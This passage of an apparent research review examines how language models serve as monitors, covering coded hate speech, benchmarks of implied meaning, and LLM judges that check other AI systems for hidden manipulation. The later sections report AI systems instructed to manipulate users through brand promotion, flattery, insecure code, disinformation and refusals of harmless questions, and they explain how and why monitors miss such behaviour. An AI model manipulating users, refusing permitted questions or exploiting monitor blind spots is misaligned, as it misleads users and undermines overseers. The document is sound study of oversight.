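|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23% | 42% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 42% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 15% | 17% | 52% |

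Search helped the models much more than a sentence using the word did, but even with search, no model could define nine of the 46 words that were new to all three. Two of those nine could be defined by at least one model from a sentence, so it is worth giving a monitor both.

Search has two weaknesses against codes in particular. First, it finds an explanation only if someone has published one, which usually happens after outsiders notice the code. Second, the monitor has to recognise when to search. In the experiment, the models were given a specific word to define. A monitor that reads "jogger" in a post has no obvious reason to look it up, and searching for every ordinary word in every post would be slow and expensive.

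An updated glossary solves the second problem, because software can match a listed term whether or not the monitor would flag it on its own. The entries need dates as well as meanings, because a group may drop a term after it is listed while other people keep using it innocently. If the monitor still treats the term as a likely code, its precision falls and the entry helps it catch almost nothing.

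Members of a community and the people it targets could report codes earlier than journalists do. Members of hostile groups have little reason to help, as Mendelsohn and colleagues found with their glossary, but the targets of abuse do, and they see many of the posts. Their reports would need checking, since someone who expects insults may find them in innocent remarks. Informants could also reduce false alarms. For example, the creators Steen and colleagues interviewed could have told TikTok that "lebean" was harmless.

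The fourth remedy is to read a whole account instead of a single post. In the earlier example of a health forum where 10% of members opposed vaccines, one use of "big pharma" raised the probability that a writer was among them to 53%. Suppose the same writer also uses a second phrase that, like the first, is ten times as common among opponents, and that the two phrases are otherwise unrelated:

odds = (1/9) × 10 × 10 ≈ 11 to 1

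The probability is now about 92%. An account's history can also help with an undocumented code, because an odd use of "jogger" is more suspicious from someone who has used several known racist codes.

This remedy can cause false alarms. A researcher who studies antisemitism, or a campaigner who exposes it, may use more dog whistles than most antisemites do. A monitor that counted the phrases without checking whose views they expressed would rate these accounts the worst of all. A long history can also bias the monitor against a harmless new post. A new account has no history to read, so people who expect a ban can open another.

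### What obscurity costs the writer

Changing a code also has a drawback for its users, because some readers will no longer understand it. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, tried to measure this trade-off between avoiding detection and being understood. They altered 20 sentences of Covid misinformation in seven ways and to five degrees, which gave 700 versions. Seven language models then judged whether each version contained misinformation and tried to reconstruct the original words.

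In general, the more a sentence had been altered, the less often the models flagged it and the less often they recovered the original words. The researchers estimated how much alteration made GPT-4o-mini fail at each task half the time. For four of the seven kinds of alteration, it took less change to stop the model from recovering the words than to stop it from flagging the sentence. If human readers were like GPT-4o-mini, a writer using one of these four methods would lose most of the audience before escaping detection.

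But Fillies and colleagues tested no people, and they counted a reconstruction as correct only if it was at least 95% similar to the original, whereas a person can miss a word and still get the point. People in the same community also share jokes, news and earlier conversations, and the researchers expect this common knowledge to help them understand much more heavily altered text. A monitor without that knowledge understands less of the text than the intended audience does, and the writer can take advantage of the difference.

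How much a writer loses by using a new code also depends on whom they want to reach. Someone spreading a false health claim wants as many strangers as possible to understand it, so the wording has to stay close to ordinary language, which a monitor has a good chance of decoding. Members of a closed group can agree on a new word in a private chat and then use it in public. Outsiders won't understand the word, but the group loses little unless it is trying to recruit them.

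## Whether larger models and step-by-step reasoning help

Larger models are usually better at inferring what a speaker means, but training method matters at least as much as size. Small models released in 2025 and 2026 come close to average human scores on the older tests. Step-by-step reasoning helps with remarks whose meaning depends on the situation, but it can also make a model take ordinary words too literally or suspect sarcasm in sincere remarks.

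### Four things that can improve

Suppose a Black family views a house, and a neighbour writes in the street's group chat, "Joggers at number 12 again. Let's give them a proper welcome." A newer monitor might flag this message when an older one did not, for any of four reasons.

| What improves | What it means here | What measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a code | The monitor recognises the racist code "jogger" | Asking the model to define codes |
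| Inference from context | It works out that the "welcome" is a threat | Items in ordinary words that include the necessary context |
| Threshold for flagging | It needs less certainty before it flags a message, although the writer may mean runners | Misses and false alarms, counted separately |
| Willingness to act | It reports the threat once it has recognised it | What the model does after explaining a text correctly |

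An accuracy score doesn't show why a model failed. For example, GPT-4's low accuracy on Gole and Miranskyy's Reddit comments may have come mainly from a threshold that was too low. A larger model still won't have learned a code that people coined after its training data ended. A model that has learned a code also may not act on it. In DogBench, the larger model of each pair wrote slightly more harmful text in response to dog whistles, although it may have decoded them better.

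Most tests of size and reasoning measure inference, because their items use ordinary words and describe the situation.

### Size and instruction tuning

Ruis and colleagues built their test from 600 short exchanges in which an indirect reply means yes or no. In one, a person asks "Want to stay for a nightcap?" and the other answers "I've gotta get up early", which means no. The researchers wrote out each exchange twice, ending one version with "which means no" and the other with "which means yes". A model was right if it gave the sensible version the higher probability. The researchers couldn't get these probabilities from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which a later version of the paper added, so they had those models answer yes or no. Guessing would score 50%. Five people answered each item, and the human average was 86%.

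The models differed in their training. A base model has learned only to predict text. Instruction tuning trains it further on tasks worded as instructions. Some developers write one instruction for a whole dataset, while others write one for each example, which gives the model much more varied instructions.

| | No examples in the prompt | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, base model | 58% | 69% |
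| Cohere 52B, base model | 59% | 65% |
| Flan-T5 11B, one instruction per dataset | 61% | 62% |
| Cohere-command 52B, one instruction per example | 60% | 75% |
| GPT-4 | 82% | 82% |

The two Cohere models give the clearest comparison, because Ruis and colleagues say the models differ only in instruction tuning. With five examples in the prompt, the instruction-tuned model scored ten points higher. The evidence from OpenAI's models is weaker, because OpenAI hadn't published exactly how it trained them.

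Cohere-command's score rose from 60% to 73% when it was given a single example. One example can hardly teach a model to understand indirect answers. Scores didn't fall when Ruis and colleagues put random answers in the examples, so the examples mainly showed the model what kind of answer to give. Without examples, the model probably leaned too far towards "yes" or "no", which is a threshold problem.

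Size had a less consistent effect. Only one series, OpenAI's early instruction-tuned models, improved significantly with size when the prompt contained no examples. Its four models scored 56.5%, 64.5%, 69.0% and 72.3% from smallest to largest, so each increase in size added less than the one before.

With five examples in the prompt, GPT-3 gained about 0.04 points for every extra billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and Cohere-command gained 0.15. Assuming gains stayed linear, Ruis and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 would match the human average at 642 billion parameters and Cohere-command at 125 billion. These estimates are too low if gains shrink as models grow. If each tenfold increase in size added the same number of points, Cohere-command would need about 1,500 billion parameters.

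GPT-4's lead over Cohere-command came mostly from replies that mean the same thing in almost any context, such as "Some" in answer to "You know all these people?" The two models were about equally accurate on replies whose meaning depends on context, like the one about getting up early, and a monitor has to interpret many of these.

In *PUB*, Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues (2024) tested nine models on 14 multiple-choice tasks with 28,000 items and found a more mixed pattern. Average scores rose somewhat with size, but even the largest models were sensitive to small changes in a task. In one task, a model had to decide whether a figurative reply agreed with the first speaker. In another, built from the same dataset, the reply began with a word like "yes" or "true", and the model had to decide whether it was sincere or sarcastic. Models with more than 13 billion parameters scored 13 points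 lower on the sarcasm task than on the agreement task, while people did about equally well on both.

Llama 2 70B often mistook agreement for sarcasm. When one speaker called a book a quick, entertaining read and the other agreed that it was "a fun little jog", the model took the reply as sarcastic disagreement. It was better at recognising real sarcasm than sincere agreement.

Instruction tuning brought the 11-billion-parameter T5 close to human scores on many of the tasks, but the chat versions of Llama 2 did only slightly better than the base versions. That small gain seems to conflict with the large effect that Ruis and colleagues found. Part of the explanation may be that Sravanthi and colleagues report each model's best result from four kinds of prompt, so a base model that failed with an unfamiliar format could still do well with another.

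Newer models reach similar scores at a much smaller size. In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran several of them on the yes-or-no test and on a *PUB* task about metonymy. In "I drive a BMW", for example, "BMW" means a car rather than the company.

| | Yes-or-no replies | Metonymy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 83% | 72% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 74% | 75% |
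| People | 86% | 80% |

Qwen3 8B scored 80% on the yes-or-no test. GPT-3 had scored 58% without examples despite having over 20 times as many parameters, so size alone can't explain the improvement.

### What step-by-step reasoning changes

GPT-4's score on the yes-or-no test rose from 82% to 86.5% when its prompt included examples of step-by-step reasoning. Without these examples, GPT-4 got one exchange wrong under all six wordings of the prompt. In that exchange, A asks whether there is a bus to the station, and B says "You can't rely on it", which implies that there is one. With reasoning, GPT-4 got it right under five of the six wordings. But reasoning lowered the score of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-001, by seven points.

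In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of reasoning by changing only how much reasoning text each model wrote. They tested 40 open models and seven closed ones.

Some of their items tested the inference from "some" to "not all". Strictly speaking, "Some of the batches passed inspection" would still be true if every batch had passed. Reasoning made 30 of the 40 open models less likely to draw this inference or the similar one from "or" to "not both". GPT-5 was about 20 points less likely to draw either inference at high reasoning effort than at minimal effort.

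Inferences that depend on context improved. These are the changes for Qwen3 8B:

| | Change with reasoning |
|---|---|
| Takes "some" to mean "not all" | −28 points |
| Takes "or" to mean "not both" | −36 points |
| Accuracy on figurative language | +11 points |
| Accuracy on six *PUB* tasks | +10 points |
| Accuracy on the yes-or-no test | +7 points, small enough to be due to chance |

Kou and colleagues also cut off the reasoning text at different points and asked for an answer. Qwen3 8B took "some" to mean "not all" in 36% of cases with no reasoning, in 52% after the first 128 tokens (short pieces of text) and in 1% at the end. The model moved towards this ordinary interpretation early in its reasoning, then rejected it in favour of strict logic. Using the early answer instead of the final one raised accuracy on held-out items only from 1% to 21%.

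Reasoning can also shift a model's threshold for answering "yes". Magistral Small seemed to draw the "not all" inference more often after reasoning, but mainly because it had become more likely to answer "yes" in general. It also did so more often when the researchers removed the sentence it was supposed to interpret. The same shift explained much of a similar rise in Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Gains on constructed items may not carry over to real conversation. Kou and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B on the telephone conversations collected by Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues. Step-by-step reasoning raised its recognition of implicatures only from 36% to 39%, or by about one item out of 50.

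For sarcasm, the kind of reasoning matters a great deal. Yao and colleagues compared several prompts on four collections of online comments, tweets and television dialogue:

- Chain of contradiction: the model identifies the apparent sentiment, then the real intention, and finally checks whether they clash.
- Graph of cues: the model picks one cue after another, such as punctuation or topic, until it is confident.
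- Bagging of cues: the model judges the text several times using random sets of cues, and the majority decides.

The tests also included a method called tensor of cues, which adds layers trained on labelled examples. The table gives F1 scores, averaged first over sarcastic and sincere texts and then over the four collections.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 68% | 73% | 45% |
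| Open-ended step-by-step reasoning | 56% | 73% | 45% |
| Chain of contradiction | 71% | 75% | 45% |
| Graph of cues | 67% | 73% | 55% |
| Bagging of cues | 67% | 70% | 60% |
| Tensor of cues (trained) | not tested | not tested | 65% |

The paper's summary gives an improvement of 3.5% for the stronger models. In the detailed results, chain of contradiction improved on the best existing prompt by about 3 points for GPT-4o (4.2% in relative terms) and about 1.5 points for Claude (2.0%).

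Yao and colleagues tested whether recognising sarcasm is a step-by-step process, but their results don't settle the question. A sequential prompt worked best for the stronger models, while a trained, non-sequential method worked best for Llama. With a plain question, Llama's accuracy averaged about 54% but its F1 was only 45%, which happens when a model gives the same answer most of the time. Training may therefore have corrected Llama's threshold for calling a text sarcastic more than it improved its understanding. All three prompting methods produced more false alarms than misses, because the models were too sensitive to exaggeration, negative remarks and harsh words.

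In *Pragmatic Metacognitive Prompting Improves LLM Performance on Sarcasm Detection*, Lee, Fong and colleagues (2025) had models analyse each text twice. In the first pass, the model compared what the speaker implied with what the speaker thought. In the second, it considered points such as presuppositions, intent and pretence, reconsidered its first analysis and decided whether the text was sarcastic. GPT-4o reached 87% accuracy on tweets and 79% on television dialogue, compared with 64% and 67% when asked a plain question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved on tweets but lost two points on dialogue.

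The exact gains are uncertain because Lee and colleagues took the plain-question scores from Yao and colleagues instead of rerunning that test. Their table also repeats Llama's scores in two of Claude's rows. They did use the same prompt on two sizes of Llama 3, and the 70B model beat the 8B model by about 3 points on tweets but by 19 points on dialogue, where a model has to use the preceding lines.

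### Training models to infer what is implied

Developers can also train a model to interpret implied meaning. *Understand the Implication* (Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025) introduces ImpliedMeaningPreference, a dataset of about 66,200 items. Each item contains an indirect answer, reasoning that leads to the right interpretation and reasoning that leads to the wrong one. GPT-4o-mini wrote the correct reasoning. When prompted to justify the wrong interpretation, it usually justified the right one, so a linguist wrote 50 templates for the incorrect reasoning.

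They trained three models of about one to two billion parameters, either to imitate the correct reasoning or to prefer it to the incorrect reasoning. Including reasoning raised F1 by an average of 11 points over training on "yes" and "no" labels alone. Much of that average comes from one unusual result: training on labels lowered Llama 3.2 1B's F1 from 57% to 45%, whereas training it to imitate the reasoning raised it to 82%. The average gain in the other five comparisons was about six points, and in one of them F1 was lower with reasoning than with labels alone.

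The reported gain of 16 points on tasks outside the training data is also measured against training on labels. Compared with Gemma 2 2B before this training, imitating the reasoning raised average F1 by only 3 points on three tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but from 32% to 63% on three other tasks. One of those three was the yes-or-no test by Ruis and colleagues. That task wasn't entirely new to the model, because the training data included new answers to its questions. When Park and colleagues tried a version of this method on Qwen3 8B, it helped on the yes-or-no test but not on the others.

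GPT-4o-mini also graded the trained Gemma model's reasoning and judged it correct in 29% of the cases where the final answer was wrong. For example, the model reasoned that someone with "a number of things to do this weekend" probably had significant commitments, then answered "no" when asked whether they had big plans. A person who reads a monitor's reasoning could catch such errors.

Park and colleagues' method, PragReST, has a model write its own training problems, without human labels or a stronger model as a teacher. Qwen3 14B wrote 6,000 problems, and the researchers kept the 3,000 it rated highest. They then prompted it to solve these by considering what the speaker would have said if they had meant something else. For example, when a host asks how dinner was and a guest replies "The plates were lovely", the guest would probably have praised the food if they had liked it.

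The researchers then trained the model on its successful solutions, with the instruction to consider alternatives removed, so that it learned to consider them unprompted. Finally, they rewarded it for answers that matched the intended ones, again using the model itself as the judge.

Across three tests, average accuracy rose by 5.4 points for Qwen3 8B and 5.5 for Qwen3 14B. The same training without the comparison of alternatives raised the 14B model's accuracy by about 3 points, so the comparison added about 2.5. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge didn't consistently fall. The test questions came from existing benchmarks rather than the model's own problems, so this is better evidence of transfer than the ImpliedMeaningPreference results.

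On one test, errors from missing the speaker's intention fell from 40 to 22, and errors from reading too literally fell from 30 to 15. Errors from inferring more than the context supports didn't fall. A monitor trained this way might therefore miss fewer insinuations without getting better at recognizing innocent remarks.

### Whether the gap with people closes

After PragReST training, Qwen3 14B caught up with the average person on the yes-or-no test. It scored 86.5% and people averaged 86.2%, a difference of about two items out of 600. Ruis and colleagues found that some of the human errors they examined came from ambiguous items or wrong labels, so the test can show little further progress. They give the best human score as 92% in one place and 89.8% in another.

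Researchers respond to high scores by making harder tests, often by leaving out questions that models already answer correctly. This can exaggerate the gap between models and people. Suppose that two models and a group of people each miss 100 of 1,000 questions. Of the 100 that the first model misses, the second model also misses 60, but the people miss only 10. If researchers keep just those 100 questions, the second model scores 40% and the people score 90%, although both scored 90% on the full test.

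The 400 hardest items in Arai and Ren's DRInQ may have this problem, since the researchers chose some of them because people had disagreed with GPT-4o. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed trivially easy items when they adapted existing datasets, including *PUB*, for *AwarenessBench*. Scores on the adapted datasets are therefore not comparable with scores on the originals, although more advanced models still tended to do better on the benchmark as a whole.

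Newer models also do much better on some deliberately difficult questions. In *BrainBench* (2026), which tests for gaps in common sense, GPT-4o answered 33% of the questions about social intent correctly, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning answered 80%. The published percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each score is probably based on only about 15 answers.

The telephone conversations are better evidence that a gap between models and people remains. They are real speech, and GPT-5.4 Thinking recognised far fewer of the implicatures than people did, though perhaps partly because it answered cautiously. There is therefore good evidence that the gap closes with scale for short exchanges that supply their own context, but much weaker evidence for ordinary conversation.

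Stronger models may have narrowed the gap further. The newest closed models that Kou and colleagues tested include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Park and colleagues tested only small open models. Kou and colleagues also used GPT-6 as an extra rater on 20 scenarios in which a speaker says "some" after checking either all of the objects or only part of them. "Some" is misleading if the speaker checked all the objects and found that they were all the same, but fine if the speaker checked only part of them. GPT-6 gave the intended answer in all 20 scenarios, but a model that was wrong one time in ten would still have a 12% chance of a perfect score.

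## Language models judging the outputs of other AI systems

A language model can usually recognise overt manipulation in another AI system's output if the prompt describes the kind of manipulation to look for. If the prompt asks only a general question about hidden aims, some models miss half of the manipulation and others flag most harmless outputs. Manipulation is also rare in ordinary use, so even a fairly accurate judge would be wrong about most of the outputs it flags.

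### What changes when the writer is an AI system

AI systems can insinuate much as people do. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked whether to recommend Chevrolet or Dongfeng cars to friends. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 referred to "Cheapskate Chevrolet" and then favoured Dongfeng.

Slanted framing also appears in AI outputs. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) explains that a response can be biased through what it emphasises, leaves out or implies, even when every fact in it is correct. For example, a model can dismiss a user's view just by putting the user's words in scare quotes. As in human speech, vague phrases such as "some experts believe" can suggest a conclusion that the writer can later disown.

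A monitor can learn a dog whistle from the posts of the community that uses it, but this clue is also missing when an assistant slants its answers. The assistant needs no such community, because its target is the user and the slant works best if nobody notices it. Such slanting is closer to Saul's covert dog whistles than to Grice's irony, in which the speaker wants to be understood.

The monitor also has less information about the speaker. A person's old posts are a fairly good guide to their views, but the same model can behave differently after an update or under another company's instructions. A judge built on the same model doesn't necessarily recognise its own writing either, so a model that can produce a kind of text may not be good at judging it. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write short German chat messages and then judge whether people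 or AI systems had written them. Neither model labelled more than 14% of its own messages as AI-written. Claude's confidence ratings separated AI messages from human ones better than chance, with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, so it had some relevant information that its yes-or-no answers didn't show.

AI systems are easier to investigate than people in one respect, because an auditor can ask an assistant the same question a hundred times, or change one detail and compare the answers.

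### Ten kinds of hidden intention

Srivastav and colleagues use "hidden intention" to mean a covert pattern in a model's outputs that steers what users believe or do. Such a pattern can arise without anyone planning it, as when training a model to win users' approval makes it flatter them. The researchers drew up ten categories of hidden intention based on research on persuasion, and built a test in which each kind appears only when the user asks about certain topics.

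| Category | What the output does | Topics that set it off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic vagueness | Hedges to avoid a clear answer | AI; exercise |
| Authority bias | Claims expertise or invents citations | Law; science |
| Safetyism | Refuses or avoids a harmless question | Pizza; plants |
| Simulated consensus | Invents widespread agreement | Intermittent fasting; swimming |
| Unsafe coding | Supplies insecure code | Python; Java |
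| Commercial manipulation | Promotes one brand | Cars (Mercedes); laptops (Lenovo) |
| Political manipulation | Promotes an extreme ideology | Immigration; equality |
| Selective personalisation | Flatters users and agrees with them | Electric cars; remote work |
| Emotional manipulation | Makes a vulnerable user feel guilty | Food; work |
| Disinformation and bias | States falsehoods confidently | China; Russia |

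Before building the test, they looked for these behaviours in three publicly available models, using five prompts per category. Every model showed the behaviour at least once. This doesn't show how common the behaviours are, and some prompts encouraged them. One prompt addressed the model as a licensed pharmacist, and an answer beginning "As a licensed pharmacist" counted as authority bias.

For the main test, the researchers instructed two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, to manipulate the user on the chosen topics and answer normally otherwise. They used 400 prompts per category, or 4,000 in total, and about half of the answers were manipulative. They labeled each answer by whether the model was supposed to manipulate the user. Three annotators checked 40 answers per category, and their majority vote matched the labels on 87.5% to 100% of them.

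The researchers first tried small classifiers trained on labelled answers. These did well on the topics they were trained on, but their F1 fell below 15% for several categories when the same manipulation appeared under a new topic. The researchers then turned to LLM judges, which need no training on particular topics.

### Specific and open-ended questions

Each judge saw a user's prompt and the answer, and had to classify the answer as manipulative or not. Srivastav and colleagues compared three kinds of instruction. The first described the category being tested, the second defined all ten categories, and the third was a more general question about hidden intentions. The third listed six broad cues, such as vague phrasing, unwarranted authority and emotional appeals, but didn't mention insecure code, product promotion or refusals.

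In each cell below, the first figure is the FNR (manipulative answers missed) and the second is the FPR (clean answers flagged).

| | Told the category | Given all ten definitions | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% / 10% | 9% / 29% | 20% / 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% / 11% | 18% / 21% | 27% / 10% |
| o3 | 22% / 10% | 33% / 13% | 52% / 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% / 15% | not tested | 2% / 66% |

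The specific prompts helped partly because the judge had something definite to check. For safetyism, GPT-4.1 only had to check whether the response answered the user's question. It missed 1% of the evasive answers with this prompt, 17% with all ten definitions and 32% with the open-ended prompt. It flagged about a quarter of the clean answers with all three prompts, so the specific question didn't cause more false alarms.

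Strategic vagueness was the hardest category to detect with the open-ended prompt. GPT-4.1 missed 96% of the vague answers, and GPT-5.4 caught only one of about 200, even though vague phrasing was the first cue on the list. With the specific prompt, GPT-4.1 missed 23% and GPT-5.4 missed 53%. The judges may have missed vague answers because assistants often hedge for good reasons. One vague answer said that exercise "may potentially" help with blood pressure and advised the user to see a doctor first.

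Giving a judge every definition at once can make it flag too many clean answers. GPT-4.1 flagged 1% of the clean political answers when told to look for political manipulation, but 88% when given all ten definitions. GPT-5.4 flagged 6% of the same answers when given all ten, so operators need to test a prompt on the model they plan to use.

### Precision when manipulation is rare

Half of the test answers were manipulative, which is far more than a monitor would normally see. The expected precision at any other prevalence follows from the two error rates. If π is the prevalence, the monitor correctly flags a share (1 − FNR) × π of all outputs and wrongly flags a share FPR × (1 − π). Therefore:

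precision = (1 − FNR) × π / [(1 − FNR) × π + FPR × (1 − π)]

With the open-ended prompt and a prevalence of 1%, this gives:

GPT-4.1: 0.80 × 0.01 / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.19 × 0.99) = 0.0080 / 0.1961 ≈ 4%

GPT-5.4: 0.73 × 0.01 / (0.73 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99) = 0.0073 / 0.1063 ≈ 7%

If 100 of 10,000 outputs were manipulative, GPT-4.1 would catch 80 of them and wrongly flag about 1,880 clean outputs. GPT-5.4 would catch 73 and wrongly flag 990.

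| Prevalence | Precision of GPT-4.1 | Precision of GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% | 88% |
| 10% | 32% | 45% |
| 1% | 4% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

When harm is rare, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate. If GPT-5.4 caught every manipulative output, its precision at 1% prevalence would rise only from 7% to 9%. If it still missed 27% but flagged only 1% of clean outputs, its precision would be 42%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about Pinterest's system for estimating how often people see content that breaks the platform's rules. At a prevalence of 0.1%, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false.

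How common harmful outputs are in real use depends on what counts as harmful. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 rate conversations from a sample of 1.5 million on Claude.ai. It rated 0.076% of them as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because the assistant had confirmed a delusion. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias.

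The 0.076% of conversations rated "severe" includes any false alarms, so the judge can't have wrongly given that rating to more than about 0.076% of conversations. A judge with narrow criteria and a high bar can therefore have a far lower FPR than o3's 3%, the lowest average in the hidden-intentions test. It is less clear how much severe harm the judge misses. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but by that standard "moderate" is an acceptable rating for a severe case.

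A monitor will also be more precise where harm is more common. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for harm to the user's beliefs, values or actions in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. At that prevalence, GPT-5.4's error rates would give a precision of 39%, which may still be too low for many purposes. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested whether models could predict misconduct from the beginning of a task. At a prevalence of 8%, no model reached 70% precision while missing at most 25% of the misconduct.

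### Whether newer models do better

Srivastav and colleagues conclude that more capable models don't reliably detect more. Their main evidence is that average F1 with the open-ended prompt fell from 77% for GPT-4.1 to 75% for GPT-5.4.

But F1 depends on prevalence, and the reported scores come from a test in which half of the answers were manipulative. At a prevalence of 1%, the two models' average error rates would give an F1 of about 8% for GPT-4.1 and 13% for GPT-5.4, which reverses the ranking. Most operators would probably prefer GPT-5.4, because in the example of 10,000 outputs it would miss seven more manipulative outputs but raise about 890 fewer false alarms.

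The same problem affects the finding that all ten definitions work better than the open-ended prompt. At 1% prevalence, the definitions would lower precision from 4% to 3% for GPT-4.1, from 7% to 4% for GPT-5.4 and from 14% to 5% for o3.

GPT-5.4 might simply have a higher threshold for calling an answer manipulative. Signal detection theory offers a way to check. It treats a judge as having a certain amount of evidence about each text and flagging the text if the evidence exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas, where H is the share of harmful texts caught:

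sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(FPR)

threshold: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FPR)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. A higher d′ means the judge separates harmful from harmless texts better. A positive c means it is biased against flagging texts, and a negative c means it is biased towards flagging them. For GPT-5.4, z(0.73) ≈ 0.61 and z(0.10) ≈ −1.28, so d′ ≈ 1.9 and c ≈ 0.3. The table applies the formulas to the average error rates with the open-ended prompt.

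| | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 52% | 3% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 10% | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 19% | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2% | 66% | 1.6 | −1.2 |

GPT-5.4 differs from GPT-4.1 mainly in how readily it flags answers, but it also seems slightly better at telling manipulative answers from clean ones. If it flagged enough answers to match GPT-4.1's 20% miss rate, it would wrongly flag about 15% of clean answers, compared with GPT-4.1's 19%. The same calculation suggests that o3 and Claude Opus 4, which look like opposites, separate manipulative from clean answers about equally well. These are rough estimates, because the averages combine ten very different categories and the calculation assumes bell curves of equal width.

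From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, F1 rose in five categories and fell in five. On selective personalisation, GPT-5.4 missed 41% of the flattering answers, up from 17% for GPT-4.1, but wrongly flagged 13%, down from 34%. The d′ is 1.4 for both models, so only the threshold changed. GPT-5.4 did worse on unsafe code, missing 58% of it compared with 28% for GPT-4.1, while both models flagged about 12% of the clean code. It did much better on disinformation, where the FPR fell from 25% to under 2% and misses rose from under 2% to 6%. These results don't rule out that capability helps, but one pair of models can't settle the question.

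Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that low sensitivity calls for a better model, while a badly placed threshold calls for recalibration. They had five models check an AI assistant's restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. When the assistant included a detailed account of how carefully it had checked everything, the judges' accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Their sensitivity didn't fall, as they caught practically every error with or without the account, but the share of correct recommendations they rejected rose from 39% to 60%.

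Srivastav and colleagues also read the reasoning text of one judge, QwQ-32B, and report that it often rationalized manipulative answers as harmless. But with the open-ended prompt, it missed only 9% of the manipulative answers and flagged half of the clean ones, so this can't be its main weakness.

### Where the test is easy and where it is harsh

Srivastav and colleagues regard their test as a best case for detection because the manipulation is overt and each item is a single question and answer. In one example, the assistant claims to be senior legal counsel and cites cases to explain what a cease-and-desist letter is. A real assistant might flatter a user a little more in each reply or steer only users who seem vulnerable. Some AI text may also carry signals that an ordinary reading doesn't reveal.

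In other ways the test is harsher than real monitoring. Each answer has one label, which covers only the category it was written for. One answer in the commercial category recommends several products for organising photos, and the researchers label it clean because it favours no brand. But it also says that Google Photos offers unlimited storage, which Google stopped offering for free in 2021. Outdated information belongs to the disinformation category, so the test would count it as an error if an open-ended judge correctly flagged this answer.

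Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge this problem and are right that it can't explain the misses, but it could inflate the measured false-positive rates. If half of GPT-5.4's apparent false alarms were valid, its false-positive rate would be about 5% and its precision at 1% prevalence would be about 13%.

With all ten definitions, GPT-5.4 flagged 87% of the clean code, and most of those flags were probably excessive. The clean code may contain some real flaws, since small models wrote it. But the annotators checked 40 code samples, 20 of them labeled clean, and disagreed with the labels on 5. Even if all five were clean samples with real flaws, that would be only a quarter of the clean samples.

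Some of the manipulative answers are nearly impossible to recognise individually. One recommends a Mercedes for long-distance driving and mentions Honda and Toyota as cheaper alternatives. A sincere adviser could write the same thing. It counts as manipulation because the model had instructions to promote Mercedes whenever a user asked about cars, and a judge can't infer those instructions from one answer.

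### Designing a monitor for AI outputs

The prompt should include specific questions, but not all of them for every output. Suppose ten judges each look for one kind of manipulation and each wrongly flags 10% of clean outputs. If their errors were independent, at least one judge would flag 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% of clean outputs. It makes more sense to ask about brands when the user wants shopping advice and about security when the output contains code. OpenAI's grader for political bias follows this approach by scoring five specific faults, such as covering only one side of a dispute or presenting a political opinion as the model's own. An additional open-ended question could catch unlisted kinds of manipulation, but it needs a high threshold for flagging.

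The judge also needs the whole exchange. A one-sided essay is slanted if the user asked for an overview, but not if they asked for the case for one side. Earlier turns matter because distortion can build up, and a single reply might look only mildly flattering. In most of the groups of conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined for reality distortion, it grew worse as the conversation went on.

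But more context is not always better. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, three of the five judges became much more likely to reject correct work when shown an assistant's account of its own diligence, while the two Claude models barely changed. It may be better to shorten or leave out that account, at least for judges that react badly to it. Labelling each review with the restaurant it described reduced false rejections by up to 32 percentage points, because the judges no longer had to guess which evidence belonged to which option.

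One flagged output is weak evidence of a systematic slant, but a high rate of flags across many outputs is much stronger. With the open-ended prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 86.5% of the answers that promoted a brand and 26.5% of the clean ones in that category. At those rates, if an auditor asked 50 questions about cars, GPT-5.4 would flag about 43 answers from an assistant that always promoted Mercedes and about 13 from an honest one. The auditor could then count how often each brand comes first. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) offers some support for such comparisons. In that study, an LLM judge consistently rated models instructed to manipulate as more manipulative, without knowing which models had those instructions, although detection rates varied between runs.

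The EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative AI systems, and Srivastav and colleagues warn that regulators can't enforce the ban without reliable detection. But a regulator has to judge the system as a whole rather than each output, so evidence pooled across many outputs may be good enough. Pooling works less well if the system manipulates only a few users, because their conversations are a small share of the evidence unless the auditor examines that group separately.

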